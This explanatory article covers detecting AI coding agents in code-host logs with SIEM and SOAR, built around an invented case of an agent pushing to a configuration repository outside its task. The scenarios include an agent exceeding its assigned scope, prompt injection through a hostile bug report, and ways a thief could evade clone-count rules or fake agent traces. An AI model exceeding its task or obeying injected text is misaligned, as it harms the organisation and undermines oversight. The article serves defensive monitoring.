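# Detecting anomalous AI agent behaviour with SIEM and SOAR: commit patterns, IP addresses and false positives

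## How SIEM and SOAR work, and four ways they can miss an AI agent

Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from many systems, searches them with rules and raises alerts. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs prepared steps when an alert arrives, such as blocking a network address or cancelling a password. Large organisations often use the two together, with a team of analysts to review the alerts. Engineers designed both around employees and programs that do much the same thing every day. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps without needing approval for each one, and it does not closely resemble either. Companies now let agents write software, which requires access to a code host, a server such as GitHub that stores program code in repositories along with the history of every change. A commit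 is a saved change in a repository, and a push sends one or more commits to the server.

### One push, from the code host to the playbook

In an invented example, Dana, a developer at a company in Berlin, has set up an AI agent to repair failing tests in the `web-shop` repository every night. The agent runs on a company server and pushes with Dana's access token, a secret string that the code host accepts in place of her password. At 3 a.m. one night in early October, the agent pushes a commit to `deploy-config`, a repository outside its task that holds the settings for the company's live servers.

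The code host records the push in its audit log, which shows who did what, when and from where. The SIEM then has to receive that record, usually through a log stream that someone has set up on the code host. It parses the record into fields and gives the fields common names. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the American agency CISA and other partners, gives the example of a network address that one system stores as `src_ip` and another as `sourceAddress`. Unless the SIEM gives both fields the same name, a rule that searches for `src_ip` misses every record that uses `sourceAddress`. The SIEM also has to handle time zones correctly. In early October, 3 a.m. in Berlin is 1 a.m. in universal time, so a rule for pushes between 2 and 5 a.m. will miss this push if the SIEM treats universal time as local time.

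The SIEM then runs its detection rules over the record, typically every few minutes. A detection rule is a stored query or calculation over logs that raises an alert when its condition is met. Suppose the company has a rule for pushes to `deploy-config` by anyone outside the operations team. Dana is outside that team, so an alert appears in the analysts' queue. An analyst opens it, looks up what else the account did that night and asks Dana about it. The analyst may then treat the activity as an incident or decide that it needed no response, which makes the alert a false positive.

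SOAR acts at this last stage, sometimes before the analyst does. For each type of alert, it runs a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. The agency warns that a badly configured SOAR can mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and cut it off, and it advises most organisations to get their log analysis working before they automate any response. In Dana's case, a playbook that revokes her token would block her as well as the agent.

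### Four types of rule

What a rule can detect depends largely on the kind of condition it contains. Elastic's *Choose the right rule type*, part of the documentation for a commercial SIEM, lists seven rule types, four of which matter most here.

| Rule type | Elastic's name | Example on a code host |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Custom query | Someone outside the operations team pushes to `deploy-config` |
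| Count over a time window | Threshold | One account pushes 50 times in ten minutes |
| First occurrence of a value | New terms | An account pushes to a repository that it has not touched in 30 days |
| Deviation from a behaviour baseline | Machine learning | An account that normally pushes by day pushes at 3 a.m. |

Fixed-pattern rules are the most widely used type, according to Elastic, but they work only where the team can describe the misbehaviour in advance. Count-based rules need less foresight, but someone has to set a limit with a typical user in mind. First-occurrence rules need neither a pattern nor a limit. They can also watch combinations of up to three values, so the SIEM could raise an alert when a familiar account and a familiar repository appear together for the first time. However, they miss anything already seen within their history window. If Dana herself pushed to `deploy-config`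 two weeks ago, the agent's push under her name would not raise an alert.

A behaviour baseline is a record of what is normal for one person, agent or machine. The SIEM compares new activity against it. For an office worker, it might cover login hours, the systems they open and how much data they usually move. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, says the method arose because people with legitimate access can still behave in ways that deserve attention, which a permissions check will not show. The Australian Signals Directorate expects building a baseline to take at least several weeks of collecting logs, following up odd activity and tuning alerts. It warns that if an intruder is already inside during those weeks, their activity becomes part of the baseline. Baselines also become outdated as people and systems change. A query that has stopped working returns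 no results, which a team can easily mistake for a lack of suspicious activity.

### What a coding agent does in a day, and under whose name

Most of a coding agent's work is routine. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists fixing bugs, adding small features, extending tests, updating documentation and resolving conflicts between changes as tasks for the company's hosted agent. Anthropic says its hosted service for Claude Code, its coding agent, starts a task by copying the repository to a virtual machine and setting the machine's internet access. The model then edits code and runs tests, and at a stopping point it pushes a branch, a separate line of changes that a person can review before merging. According to Anthropic, a developer can run several of these sessions at once, and can also have the agent watch a proposed change and push again when an automated test fails or a reviewer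 comments. The timing of those later pushes therefore depends on the tests and the reviewers.

Vendors advertise coding agents that can work overnight. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a scheduled job that takes the top bug from a company's list at 2 a.m., attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that waits for review. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes hourly, daily and weekly runs, and its examples include fixing failing tests every night. An account that one developer shares with one agent might therefore show a push at 2:20 a.m., nothing until nine, and then three branches within a minute of each other.

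An agent's identity is the account, token or application under which its actions appear in a log, and there are three common arrangements. In the simplest, which Dana uses, the agent acts with the developer's own token. NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* has the developer paste a personal access token into the conversation with the agent. The second arrangement is a bot account. Coder, a maker of development tools, suggests a separate GitHub account with its own token and a name such as `yourname-agent`, and calls this "optional but recommended".

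With a hosted service, the provider decides whose name goes on the work, and that name can change with the feature. When a developer hands a task to GitHub's hosted agent, the commits name Copilot as author and the developer as co-author. Since March 2026 they also link to the log of the agent's session (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). But when the same agent runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes the code it pushes to the person who created the automation. Anthropic does the same for its scheduled tasks. The agent runs on Anthropic's machines, and whatever it does on GitHub "appears as you". So knowing which hosted agents its developers use isn't enough to tell a team whose name to look for.

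The best available figures on how common each arrangement is come from a survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Of the organisations that answered, 52% use an application or workload identity for their agents, 43% use a shared service account and 31% use the identity of a human user. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds, from the same survey, that 36% give the agent a dedicated identity and 12% are unsure. The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several of these arrangements at once. The survey also found that 68% said they cannot clearly distinguish what agents do from what people do. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the survey covers agents of every kind, only some of which write code, and because Aembit, a company that sells access control for software identities,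 commissioned it. It still seems safe to say that agents commonly borrow human identities, since the vendors' own instructions set them up that way.

### Four explanations for the same push

Suppose an analyst receives the alert about `deploy-config`. At least four different sequences of events could have produced nearly the same line in the audit log.

If Dana had added `deploy-config` to the agent's task the evening before, the push would be part of the agent's assigned work, and the right response would be to close the alert.

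The agent may also have exceeded its task with no outsider involved. Say the tests in `web-shop` failed because of a wrong setting in `deploy-config`, and the agent changed the setting where it found it, since Dana's token allowed that. Someone should then check the change, perhaps undo it, and give the agent a narrower token. (GitHub's hosted agent could not have done this in an ordinary run. GitHub confines each run to one repository and one branch. An agent on a company server with a developer's token has only the limits that the token and the server impose.)

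In the third story, an attacker misled the agent with hostile text, which is called prompt injection. Someone files a bug report against `web-shop` that contains instructions, the agent reads the report as part of its work, and the model follows the instructions. GitHub removes hidden text, such as comments invisible on the page, before its agent receives a report. By default, its automations also ignore events from users who lack write access to the repository. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. After such an attack, the analysts need to find the text because other agents may read it later.

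An outsider may instead have copied the token from the company's server and made the push, with no agent involved. In that case, the company has to revoke the token immediately.

These last two can overlap. Each of Anthropic's scheduled tasks can have a web address that starts it, protected by a secret token. A thief who gets that token can start the task and send it text but does not get the developer's access to GitHub, so the credential theft becomes an attempt at prompt injection. Anthropic labels the incoming text as untrusted data for this reason.

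In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a post promoting sessions at a conference of the SIEM vendor Splunk, Kumar Sharad points out that a team can use identity to establish who acted and authorisation to establish whether the action was permitted, but can't use either to establish whether it was expected. Dana's token was valid and had the right to push in all four stories. To tell them apart, a team needs the task as Dana wrote it, the text the agent read, and a record of whether an agent session was running at 3 a.m. Some of this evidence is starting to reach SIEMs. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that companies can send prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot sessions to a SIEM if an administrator switches this on. It would not help with Dana's agent, which is not Copilot.

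### Four kinds of blind spot

So far the alert has always arrived. It can fail at four points along the way, and each failure calls for a different repair:

1. The event is not in the logs, or the SIEM does not collect it.
2. The SIEM has the event, but no field in it separates agent from person.
3. The rule assumes human habits.
4. The alert fires, and then someone or something suppresses it, closes it or fails to act on it.

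The first gap, logs that never reach the SIEM, is probably the easiest to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that manage its user accounts, and so sees nothing of what happens on the other two. In the Berlin company, `deploy-config` might sit on an old server that nobody ever connected to the SIEM. Logs may also be left out to save money. Most SIEM vendors charge by log volume, and the agency advises against collecting everything, so a team could reasonably drop pushes, which are among the most ordinary events on a code host. The team may also be unable to find out which automations to expect. In GitHub's system, an automation is private to the person who created it. Even the repository's administrators can see only the sessions it starts, so no one can compile a list of approved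 night jobs to check a 3 a.m. push against.

Once the old server is connected, the SIEM receives the push, and the record names Dana. The second blind spot is that the record doesn't show whether her agent or a thief made the push. The analyst can't settle this by asking Dana, who says she was asleep, because that would be true in either case. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* documents a field called `actor_is_agent` that identifies GitHub's own agent, but it doesn't cover Dana's script. Some agents leave a mark in the commit itself. Claude Code, by default, adds a line to the commit message naming the model as co-author. The blog VelvetShark explains that one setting removes this line, so it is useful for bookkeeping but not much use against a thief.

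The third blind spot is in the rule. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive at the SIEM vendor Exabeam, notes that a person online at 3 a.m. might be a warning sign, while an agent may legitimately work at any hour. Sharad warns that judging an agent by human standards produces many false positives, while treating it as ordinary automation lets anomalies through. Neither author offers measurements, and both work for companies that sell behaviour analytics, but Dana's account shows how each error could happen. In the first weeks after she sets up the agent, a baseline rule for unusual hours fires on its legitimate work in `web-shop`. Later the baseline absorbs the night runs, and the rule stops firing on anything done under her name at night, including the push to `deploy-config`. A first-occurrence rule for account and repository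 doesn't fire either if Dana has recently worked in `deploy-config` by day. Both rules are designed for accounts used by one person with one set of habits. This push is unusual in its combination of repository and hour, which neither rule checks.

Finally, suppose the company uses a fixed-pattern rule for pushes at night, with no baseline that would treat regular night pushes as normal. The rule correctly fires at 3 a.m., but it also fired on each of the previous twenty nights, every time for a harmless repair in `web-shop`. Its precision (the share of its alerts that point to real misbehaviour) was therefore zero until now. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the result alert fatigue, in which analysts who face too many false positives miss the real event or get to it late. One analyst may have set the SIEM a week ago to suppress night alerts for Dana's account, or another may close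 this alert after reading only its title. The alert may also wait in the queue until nine because staff never trusted the company's SOAR platform enough to let a playbook run unattended. By then the new settings could have been live for six hours.

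## What a code host's logs record about an agent

The alert about `deploy-config` depends on one record in the code host's audit log, and a detection rule can use only what that record contains. GitHub publishes the fields for each type of event, so a team can check what its SIEM will receive before writing rules. The list for pushes is probably shorter than an analyst would hope.

### The fields of a push

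GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists 26 fields for `git.push`, the event that GitHub records when someone pushes. Several fields come in pairs that give a name and a number for the same thing. The table shows the fields that matter most for an agent, with invented values for Dana's case.

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `@timestamp` | 01:00:04 universal time | When the push happened, by GitHub's clock |
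| `actor` | `dana` | The account that pushed |
| `repo` | `berlin-shop/deploy-config` | The repository that received the push |
| `programmatic_access_type` | Personal access token | The kind of credential |
| `hashed_token` | `9f2c41...` | A fingerprint of the credential |
| `token_scopes` | `repo` | What the token permits |
| `user_agent` | `git/2.47` | The program that made the connection |

The list has no field for the branch, the changed files, the number of commits or their identifiers. A rule could therefore alert on any push to `deploy-config`, but it couldn't single out pushes to the branch that feeds the live servers.

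GitHub takes the actor from the credential it accepted, so the field identifies an account but not who was using it. The token fields are more helpful. GitHub's *Identifying audit log events performed by an access token* explains that `hashed_token` is a SHA-256 hash of the token. The same token always produces the same hash, and recovering the token from the hash is infeasible. If a token leaks, an analyst can search for its hash to find every audit log event performed with it.

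Dana's company could easily use this hash to tell the agent's pushes from her own. If she creates a second token and gives the agent only that one, the actor on every push is still `dana`, but the hashes differ. The hash won't distinguish the agent from a thief who copied its token, because both would produce the same hash. Teams whose developers connect with SSH keys may want to check first whether a sample record includes a hash. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced that the log "may now contain" hashes of SSH and deploy keys too, but GitHub's explanation of the token fields mentions only access tokens and apps.

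The user agent, a short text in which a program identifies itself to a server, rarely helps distinguish a coding agent from a person. A coding agent usually pushes by running `git push` in a shell, so the text names a version of Git, just as it would if Dana had typed the command. A different program could also send the same text.

GitHub lists the same 26 fields for `git.clone`, which it records when someone copies a whole repository. A clone record shows which account copied which repository and when, but not where the copy went or what it was for. Hosted agents make these records more common. Anthropic's service copies the repository at the start of each task, so a developer who starts five sessions in an hour will probably leave five clone records under one name. Someone stealing the code would leave the same kind of records.

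### Addresses, retention and streaming

None of the 26 fields is a source IP address, the network address from which the push came. Martin McCloskey of Datadog, which sells a SIEM, noted in *Monitor GitHub with Datadog Cloud SIEM* (2023) that GitHub doesn't display source addresses by default, and recommended switching them on. The addresses are still hidden by default. GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your organization* describes a setting that an owner has to enable, and labels it a public preview.

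Even with the setting on, some events have no IP address. The actor must be a member or owner of the organisation, so a bot account that a contractor runs from outside it would not qualify. If the event concerns a repository, that repository must be private or internal. GitHub (2022) said activity in public repositories would still have no addresses when it made the enterprise version of the setting generally available. An enterprise owner can enable the setting for every organisation at once, and according to GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your enterprise*, addresses then appear on both existing and new events. A SIEM that already holds copies of the older events will probably not receive them again, so it makes sense to enable the setting before collecting events.

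Logs differ between code hosts. GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples* includes `ip_address` in the standard event format, and GitLab can stream events when users push, pull or clone. If a company moves a rule based on IP addresses between GitHub and GitLab, the rule might never fire because the field is empty.

Retention limits can mislead an analyst even more. GitHub's *Viewing the audit logs for organizations in your enterprise account* lists a retention period of 180 days for the audit log in general but only seven days for Git events, which include pushes and clones. The web interface doesn't show Git events at all. An analyst who heard about the push to `deploy-config` ten days later and searched the audit log in a browser would find Dana's September changes to repository settings but no pushes by anyone, and could easily conclude that there were none.

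To keep Git events, a company has to fetch them through GitHub's programming interface (API), export them as files or have GitHub stream them. GitHub's *Audit Log Git events and REST API are generally available* (2021) offered the first two to customers of Enterprise Cloud, its plan for large organisations. Streaming is the natural choice for a SIEM, but GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* describes several ways to lose or distort data:

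- The stream covers only activity after an enterprise owner switches it on, so it can't help with last month's incident.
- GitHub holds events for a paused stream for seven days. After a longer pause some events are lost, and after three weeks the stream restarts from the present with no backlog.
- Datadog accepts only events from the past 18 hours, so a weekend's pause can lose data there even though GitHub still has it.
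- GitHub may deliver an event twice. A rule that counts pushes should discard duplicates first, presumably by the `_document_id` field.
- Requests to the API, which agents can use to open pull requests, are missing unless an owner switches them on separately. Even then the stream covers only the parts of the API that GitHub considers relevant to security.

Companies that run GitHub on their own servers have another default to change. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* says that administrators must enable Git events in the server's configuration, and that audit log searches omit these events. If `deploy-config` is on an old server of this kind, connecting the server to the SIEM may not deliver any pushes. GitHub's *Audit logging*, older documentation for self-hosted servers, describes a log file that the server keeps for seven days, so an administrator who discovers the gap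 late may be unable to recover the missing events.

### Ten commits, one push

Commits are weak evidence of who did something and when, which limits their use where the push record is thin. A commit contains a name, dates, a message and the changed lines. Git runs on the developer's or agent's machine and takes the author's name and email address from a local setting that accepts any text. Each commit has an author date, when someone first made the change, and a committer date, when someone last created or rewrote the commit. Both normally come from the machine's clock, but whoever runs Git can override either one. The code host ordinarily keeps these dates unchanged.

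GitHub checks the credential, then records the push and timestamps it with its own clock. Falsifying that record requires another account's credential or control of GitHub's systems.

Suppose Dana's agent repairs ten tests in `web-shop` on the same October night. It makes ten commits, one every six minutes from 1:33 to 2:27 a.m., and pushes them all at 2:30.

| | In the repository | In the audit log |
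|---|---|---|
| Records | Ten commits | One `git.push` event |
| Times in Berlin | 1:33, 1:39 and so on up to 2:27 | 2:30 |
| Name | Dana, from the Git settings on the company server | `dana`, from the token |
| Content | Ten messages and the changed lines | None |

If the agent had pushed after each commit, the repository would look the same, but the audit log would contain ten events six minutes apart. If it had rewritten all ten commits at 2:29 to tidy the branch, the committer dates would cluster at 2:29 while the author dates stayed spread over the hour. Someone using Dana's token could make the work look ordinary by dating all ten commits to Tuesday afternoon, but the audit log would still record the push at 2:30 a.m.

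A rule that fires on 50 pushes in ten minutes would miss a single push of 500 commits, and a rule based on commit dates depends on clocks that the suspect may control. Signing each commit would help verify the name on it, since a digital signature ties the commit to a key, but would do little to verify the dates, because the signer chooses those too.

A team that wants commits in its SIEM can use webhooks, messages that the code host sends to a company's server when something happens. GitHub suggests them as an alternative to the audit log for some purposes, and Panther, a SIEM vendor, supports them for the commit and pull request details that the audit log lacks. The client still supplies the names and dates in those messages but not their arrival times, so a team can look into commits dated long before or after they arrived. Many of those will be harmless, since developers often push work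 that is several days old.

### Developer's token, bot account or hosted service

How much these logs help with an agent depends on whose credential the agent uses. The table compares Dana's arrangement with a separate bot account and with GitHub's hosted agent working on a task a developer assigned to it.

| | Developer's token | Bot account | GitHub's hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account in the audit log | The developer | The bot | Copilot |
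| Author of the commits | Whatever Git is set to, usually the developer | Whatever Git is set to | Copilot, with the developer as co-author |
| Link to an agent session | None | None | Yes, on some events and in the commit message |
| Hardest thing to establish | Whether a person or the agent acted | Who gave the agent its task | What happened during the session, unless session records are on |

A bot account solves the problem in Dana's case. Nobody types commands as `dana-agent`, so a push under that name came from the agent or from someone who stole its token. But if six developers hand tasks to the same bot, the log no longer shows which of them started the work. This may be common, since many organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey use shared service accounts for their agents. Giving each developer a separate bot avoids the problem but adds more accounts and tokens to manage.

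Scheduled tasks don't fit the last column, because both Anthropic's and GitHub's services run them under the developer's own name. An analyst may still be able to recognise them by the type of credential. GitHub records token data when an app acts on behalf of a user, so if the service connects through an app, its activity should have a different access type from a push the developer makes with a personal token. A company can check this with a test push from each service it allows.

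### Fields and session records from the agent's vendor

GitHub has started to label the activity of its own agent. Events can contain `actor_is_agent`, `agent_session_id`, which identifies the session that produced them, and `user`, which in these events is the person who started the agent. Enterprise owners can also filter the audit log for Copilot's activity over the past 180 days.

Between April and late August 2026, GitHub added an agent field to its documentation of the events for creating a webhook and creating a secret for automated jobs. Pushes, fetches and clones still had neither an agent field nor the `actor_is_bot` field that many other events have. If the documentation is complete, a SIEM can identify a pull request opened by an agent, but not whether an agent pushed the code in it. An analyst has to match the push to the pull request by repository and time, or open the commit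 and look for the line beginning `Agent-Logs-Url`, where GitHub puts the link to the session's log.

Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* notes, citing GitHub's documentation, that the audit log does not include prompts a developer sends to Copilot on their own machine. The session streaming that GitHub announced in July captures some of these prompts. It covers the hosted agent, the command-line version of Copilot and several code editors. Each record contains a user number, a time, and the text of one request or response, which GitHub cuts off if the record would exceed one megabyte.

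The record has no separate field for a repository, a commit or a session identifier. Some of these may appear in the record's text, but a SIEM would have to extract them. Otherwise it has to match sessions to pushes by user and time, which becomes unreliable when one developer runs several sessions at once.

The feature is in public preview, so far only for enterprises that manage their users' GitHub accounts themselves or use GitHub's option to store data in a chosen region. Companies that fetch the records on demand can get only the last 48 hours, so an analyst who comes in on Monday would be too late to fetch Friday night's session.

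GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026) announced in August that usage reports, which previously combined all agent activity into a single figure, now separate the third-party agents GitHub recognises. The reports cover one day or 28 days and give the number of sessions for each agent. A company could use them to discover that its developers are using an agent nobody approved, but not to trace a particular push.

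All of these labels and records come from a vendor's description of its own product. None of them covers Dana's agent, so the company would have to collect session records on its own server. Some agents can export records of their activity or run a company's script at set points in a task. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) mentions both options and calls the work a significant undertaking.

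### Traces in the repository

Robbes and his fellow software researchers wanted to find agent-written code on GitHub without help from vendors. They read the documentation of known agents, looked through repositories that used them, and kept the clues that returned enough search results without too many false matches. The most useful clues are lines in commit messages that name an agent as co-author, branch names that start with the agent's name, and configuration files such as `CLAUDE.md` or the `.cursor` folder.

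Agents differ in where they leave these marks. In October 2025, a search for Anthropic's standard co-author address found about 2.7 million matches, while a search for branches starting with `claude/` found about 21,000. For OpenAI's Codex, there were about 2.1 million matches for branches starting with `codex/` and only 305 for its co-author address. A team that checked only co-author lines would have missed nearly all of the Codex work. The researchers warn that the counts, which come from GitHub's search page, are imprecise and include some false matches, but those errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

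In the paper's data, more than 40% of the projects with some sign of an agent had none in their commits. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it. In others, the agent may not sign its work, and some projects instruct their agents never to do so. About a fifth of the projects with agent configuration files kept all of those files out of the shared repository.

The clues also go out of date. `AGENTS.md` used to indicate Codex, but many other agents now read the same file. Robbes and colleagues expect their list to need constant revision, so a team that copies it into a SIEM should plan to update it. They also suggest looking for less obvious signs, such as unusually thorough commit messages or emojis, but warn that this approach needs careful testing and may lead to an arms race with newer models.

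Whoever writes the commit controls all of these traces, which is a bigger problem for security work than for research. A thief with Dana's token can add a co-author line so that the stolen access looks like the nightly agent, while an agent that has followed hostile instructions may leave the line out. An analyst therefore shouldn't close an alert just because a commit carries an agent's name.

### Instruction, scope and reason

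Even a complete push record, with its address and token hash, leaves the analyst without the facts that would settle the `deploy-config` case.

The instruction is missing because Dana gave it to the agent, not to GitHub. The main exception is a task that starts from an issue (a bug report or request stored beside the code). Robbes and colleagues point out that the issue's text then serves as the prompt, so anyone with access can read it. Codex also links its pull requests to a detailed record of the session, but readers must log in to OpenAI's servers to open it.

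The scope of the task is harder to recover. The `token_scopes` field records what the token allows, which in Dana's case includes both repositories, but she meant the agent to work only in `web-shop`. If she never wrote that down, no system can compare the push with it, and even a full session record would show only that she asked the agent to repair failing tests. That request could be interpreted as including or excluding a wrong setting in another repository.

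A commit message might give the reason for a change, such as "fix database address so that checkout tests pass". But the model wrote that message, and it could have written the same one if a hostile bug report had asked for the change. Session records can show what the agent read before it acted, which is better evidence than its own explanation. The company has these records for Dana's agent only if someone set up their collection before that night.

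## What published rules do with an agent, and how to write rules for IP use

A company that sends GitHub's audit log to a SIEM can start with the GitHub rules that Elastic, Datadog and Google publish. The text of a rule usually shows what would raise an alert. None of the rules discussed here mentions AI agents or comes with test results for them, so this section infers from each rule's wording how it would apply to an agent. A company's own logs could prove these inferences wrong.

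### Elastic's rule for an unusual IP address

Elastic's *Github Activity on a Private Repository from an Unusual IP* (2025) is a first-occurrence rule for pushes and clones in private repositories. The SIEM raises an alert when the source address and repository have not appeared together in the past seven days. According to Elastic, the rule runs every five minutes and searches the last nine minutes, so the searches overlap and still include records that arrive slightly late.

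Elastic gives these alerts low severity and a risk score of 21 out of 100. It also tags the rule "Noise: High" and "Profile: Aggressive", so it evidently expects many false positives. The rule would probably never fire if GitHub's IP logging were off.

The pair doesn't include the account. To see why that matters, suppose three developers at the Berlin company use agents for legitimate work in private repositories, and each agent acts under its developer's name:

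- Emil's agent runs on his laptop, which he uses at the office, at home and on trains.
- Farah's agent runs on a hosted service. Each session gets a new machine, usually with a different address.
- Dana's agent runs on the company server and connects through the company's proxy, a machine that passes on traffic for the whole office. GitHub sees the proxy's address whoever made the connection.

Farah's agent would cause the most alerts. Each session starts by cloning a repository from an IP address that is probably new for that repository. The later push comes from the same machine, so it doesn't raise a second alert. Five sessions a day could produce five alerts, and twenty developers working this way could produce 100 a day.

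Emil's agent sets off the rule whenever his laptop gets a new address, once for each private repository in use. Some home internet providers change addresses daily. Emil would cause some of these alerts without an agent, but the agent may add to them by working in more repositories.

Dana's agent raises no alerts during its nightly repairs, because people clone and push `web-shop` through the proxy every working day. Whether the rule catches the agent's 3 a.m. push to `deploy-config` on Saturday also depends on what her colleagues did that week. If someone in operations cloned that repository through the proxy on Thursday, the push would raise no alert, even if neither Dana nor her agent had ever used the repository. The alert would appear if nobody had used it through the proxy that week.

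### Networks instead of addresses

Elastic has since moved towards comparing networks. An autonomous system number (ASN) identifies a network, or group of networks, run by one operator, such as an internet provider or a cloud company. detection.fyi, a site that collects public detection rules, lists an Elastic rule dated November 2026 that fires when a user pushes to or clones a private repository from an ASN not seen for that user in seven days. The site no longer lists the rule for unusual addresses, so the new rule has probably replaced it.

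Elastic's *New GitHub Self Hosted Action Runner* (2025) makes such a comparison when someone registers a self-hosted runner, a machine that a company supplies to run GitHub's automated jobs. The rule looks up the network (ASN) of each source address, groups the events by user and ASN, and finds the first event in each group over five days. If that event happened within the last ten minutes, the SIEM treats the combination as new and raises an alert.

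This approach would remove nearly all of Farah's false alerts. Her first hosted session would raise an alert, but later sessions from the same cloud company would not, as long as she used it at least once a week. Her first session after a two-week holiday would raise another. Emil's home IP address could change every day without raising an alert, though connecting through a train's Wi-Fi might still raise one.

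The drawback is that a thief who rents a machine from the same cloud company as Farah's agent would also look familiar. Dana's push to `deploy-config` would raise no alert, because the comparison no longer includes the repository and her account uses the proxy every day.

Elastic tags the runner rule "Noise: Low" but the ASN rule for repository activity "Noise: High", probably because people seldom register runners but push and clone all day.

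### Bots and cloning sprees

Datadog's *GitHub anomalous bot git activity* targets bot accounts. Its description refers only to a bot taking a Git-related action, with no explanation of what makes the action anomalous. The instructions for analysts are more useful. Analysts should compare the bot's country, user agent, IP address and network with its usual activity, and ask its owner whether the bot should be taking that action.

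All three agents would escape the rule because they act under people's names. Even an account called `dana-agent` might escape it, since an ordinary GitHub account isn't logged as a bot just because a program uses it. In September 2025, Datadog removed a filter based on `actor_is_bot` from its rule *GitHub mass exfiltration via cloning of repositories using a personal access token* because the audit log doesn't fill in that field consistently, according to the rule's changelog.

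Datadog's companion rule, *GitHub anomalous bot org activity*, looks more promising for coding agents. It covers a bot's actions outside Git operations and pull requests. Coding agents spend most of their time on those two activities, so a bot that starts changing organisation settings deserves attention. The rule still depends on GitHub recognising the account as a bot.

Elastic's narrower rule, *GitHub Actions Unusual Bot Push to Repository* (2025), fires when `github-actions[bot]`, the account behind GitHub's automated jobs, pushes to a repository for the first time in seven days. An agent that runs inside such a job and pushes with the job's credential would appear under this name. So would jobs that format code or update version numbers, both of which Elastic lists as expected false positives. If any of these jobs has pushed to the repository in the previous seven days, the agent's first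 push there raises no alert.

Rules for cloning sprees don't need to know whether an account is a bot, and they differ mainly in what they count:

- Elastic's *GitHub Exfiltration via High Number of Repository Clones by User* (2025) fires at 25 clone events by one user in a nine-minute search. It counts repeated clones of the same repository, and public repositories too.
- Datadog's *GitHub anomalous number of repositories cloned by user* has no fixed limit. The rule compares the count with a baseline, as McCloskey's account of it explains, and Datadog warns of spikes when new staff start.
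- Datadog's rule for personal access tokens counts distinct repositories. Its alerts become more severe as the number rises, and it also checks whether the addresses are already known to be suspicious.

Farah would trigger the Elastic rule if she asked her hosted service to update the same library in 25 repositories at once. A shared bot account could trigger it more easily, since six developers who each start five sessions within a few minutes would produce 30 clones. Elastic lists shared automation accounts as a likely cause of false positives. Someone stealing code can stay below the limit by slowing to one clone every 24 seconds, which gives at most 23 in nine minutes but 150 in an hour.

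Datadog's baseline rule would probably treat Farah's first week with the agent much like a new employee's first week. Later, her baseline would include the agent's clones, so the rule would fire less often, but a thief using her account could also take more before triggering it.

### What Google's 26 rules cover

*Monitoring for Suspicious GitHub Activity with Google Security Operations (Part 1)*, by David French, describes the threat that prompted Google's set of rules. Attackers took over a developer's account, created a new access token and cloned every repository the account could reach. They used VPN services, which replace the user's IP address with the service's.

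Most of the 26 rules Google Cloud lists cover single administrative events, such as deleting a repository, making one public, disabling two-factor authentication or stopping the audit log stream. Three cover large numbers of clones or downloads, and one covers a token created through the anonymity network Tor. Judging by their names, none covers an ordinary push or the time of day.

The administrative rules should work about as well for agents as for people. A repository that becomes public needs checking no matter who changed the setting, and an agent repairing tests has no reason to change it. None of the three harmless agents would trigger an alert. Dana's agent would not trigger one either when it pushes to `deploy-config`, because a push is not an administrative event.

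One cloning rule that Google explains in full fires when a user grants access to a personal access token and then clones more than five different private repositories within 30 minutes. Google rates the alert high. The rule relies on an event that covers only fine-grained tokens, a newer type that can be limited to chosen repositories. If Dana's agent has a classic token, creating that token would not start the sequence.

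The rule is better suited to catching the attackers French describes than someone who steals an agent's credential. An agent's token is already on the server, and may have been there for months, so a thief doesn't need to create one. The rule would also raise a high-severity alert for harmless work if a developer set up a new agent with a fine-grained token and let it clone six repositories straight away.

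Google gives a similar example of a false positive, in which an engineer sets up a new laptop. Its remedy is to alert only when a commercial data service has identified the IP address as belonging to a VPN. That would prevent alerts on most laptops and hosted agents, but also on a thief using an ordinary rented server.

The table summarises the likely result for each harmless agent, assuming that the log contains IP addresses where the rule needs them.

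| Rule | Emil's laptop | Farah's hosted service | Dana's agent behind the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address for a repository | Fires when the address changes | Fires in most sessions | Usually silent |
| New network for a user | Fires in unfamiliar places | Fires at first, then silent | Silent |
| Git activity by a bot | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| 25 clones in nine minutes | Silent in normal use | Fires on large batches | Silent in normal use |
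| Clones above the user's baseline | Usually silent | Likely to fire in the first days | Usually silent |
| New token, then more than five private clones | Fires if setup matches the sequence | Fires if setup matches the sequence | Fires if setup matches the sequence |
| Administrative change | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### Impossible travel and office hours

An impossible-travel rule compares the places one identity connects from. Datadog's *Impossible travel* describes a method that raises an alert when two places are more than 500 km apart and travelling between them would require a speed above 1,000 km/h. This works for a person, who can only be in one place at a time.

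Farah can push from Berlin at 9:00 while her hosted agent pushes from Virginia at 9:10. Both pushes are legitimate, but the distance of roughly 6,700 km implies a speed of about 40,000 km/h. Giving the agent a separate token and comparing locations by token rather than by person would solve this case. It wouldn't help if the service runs two sessions at once in Virginia and Oregon.

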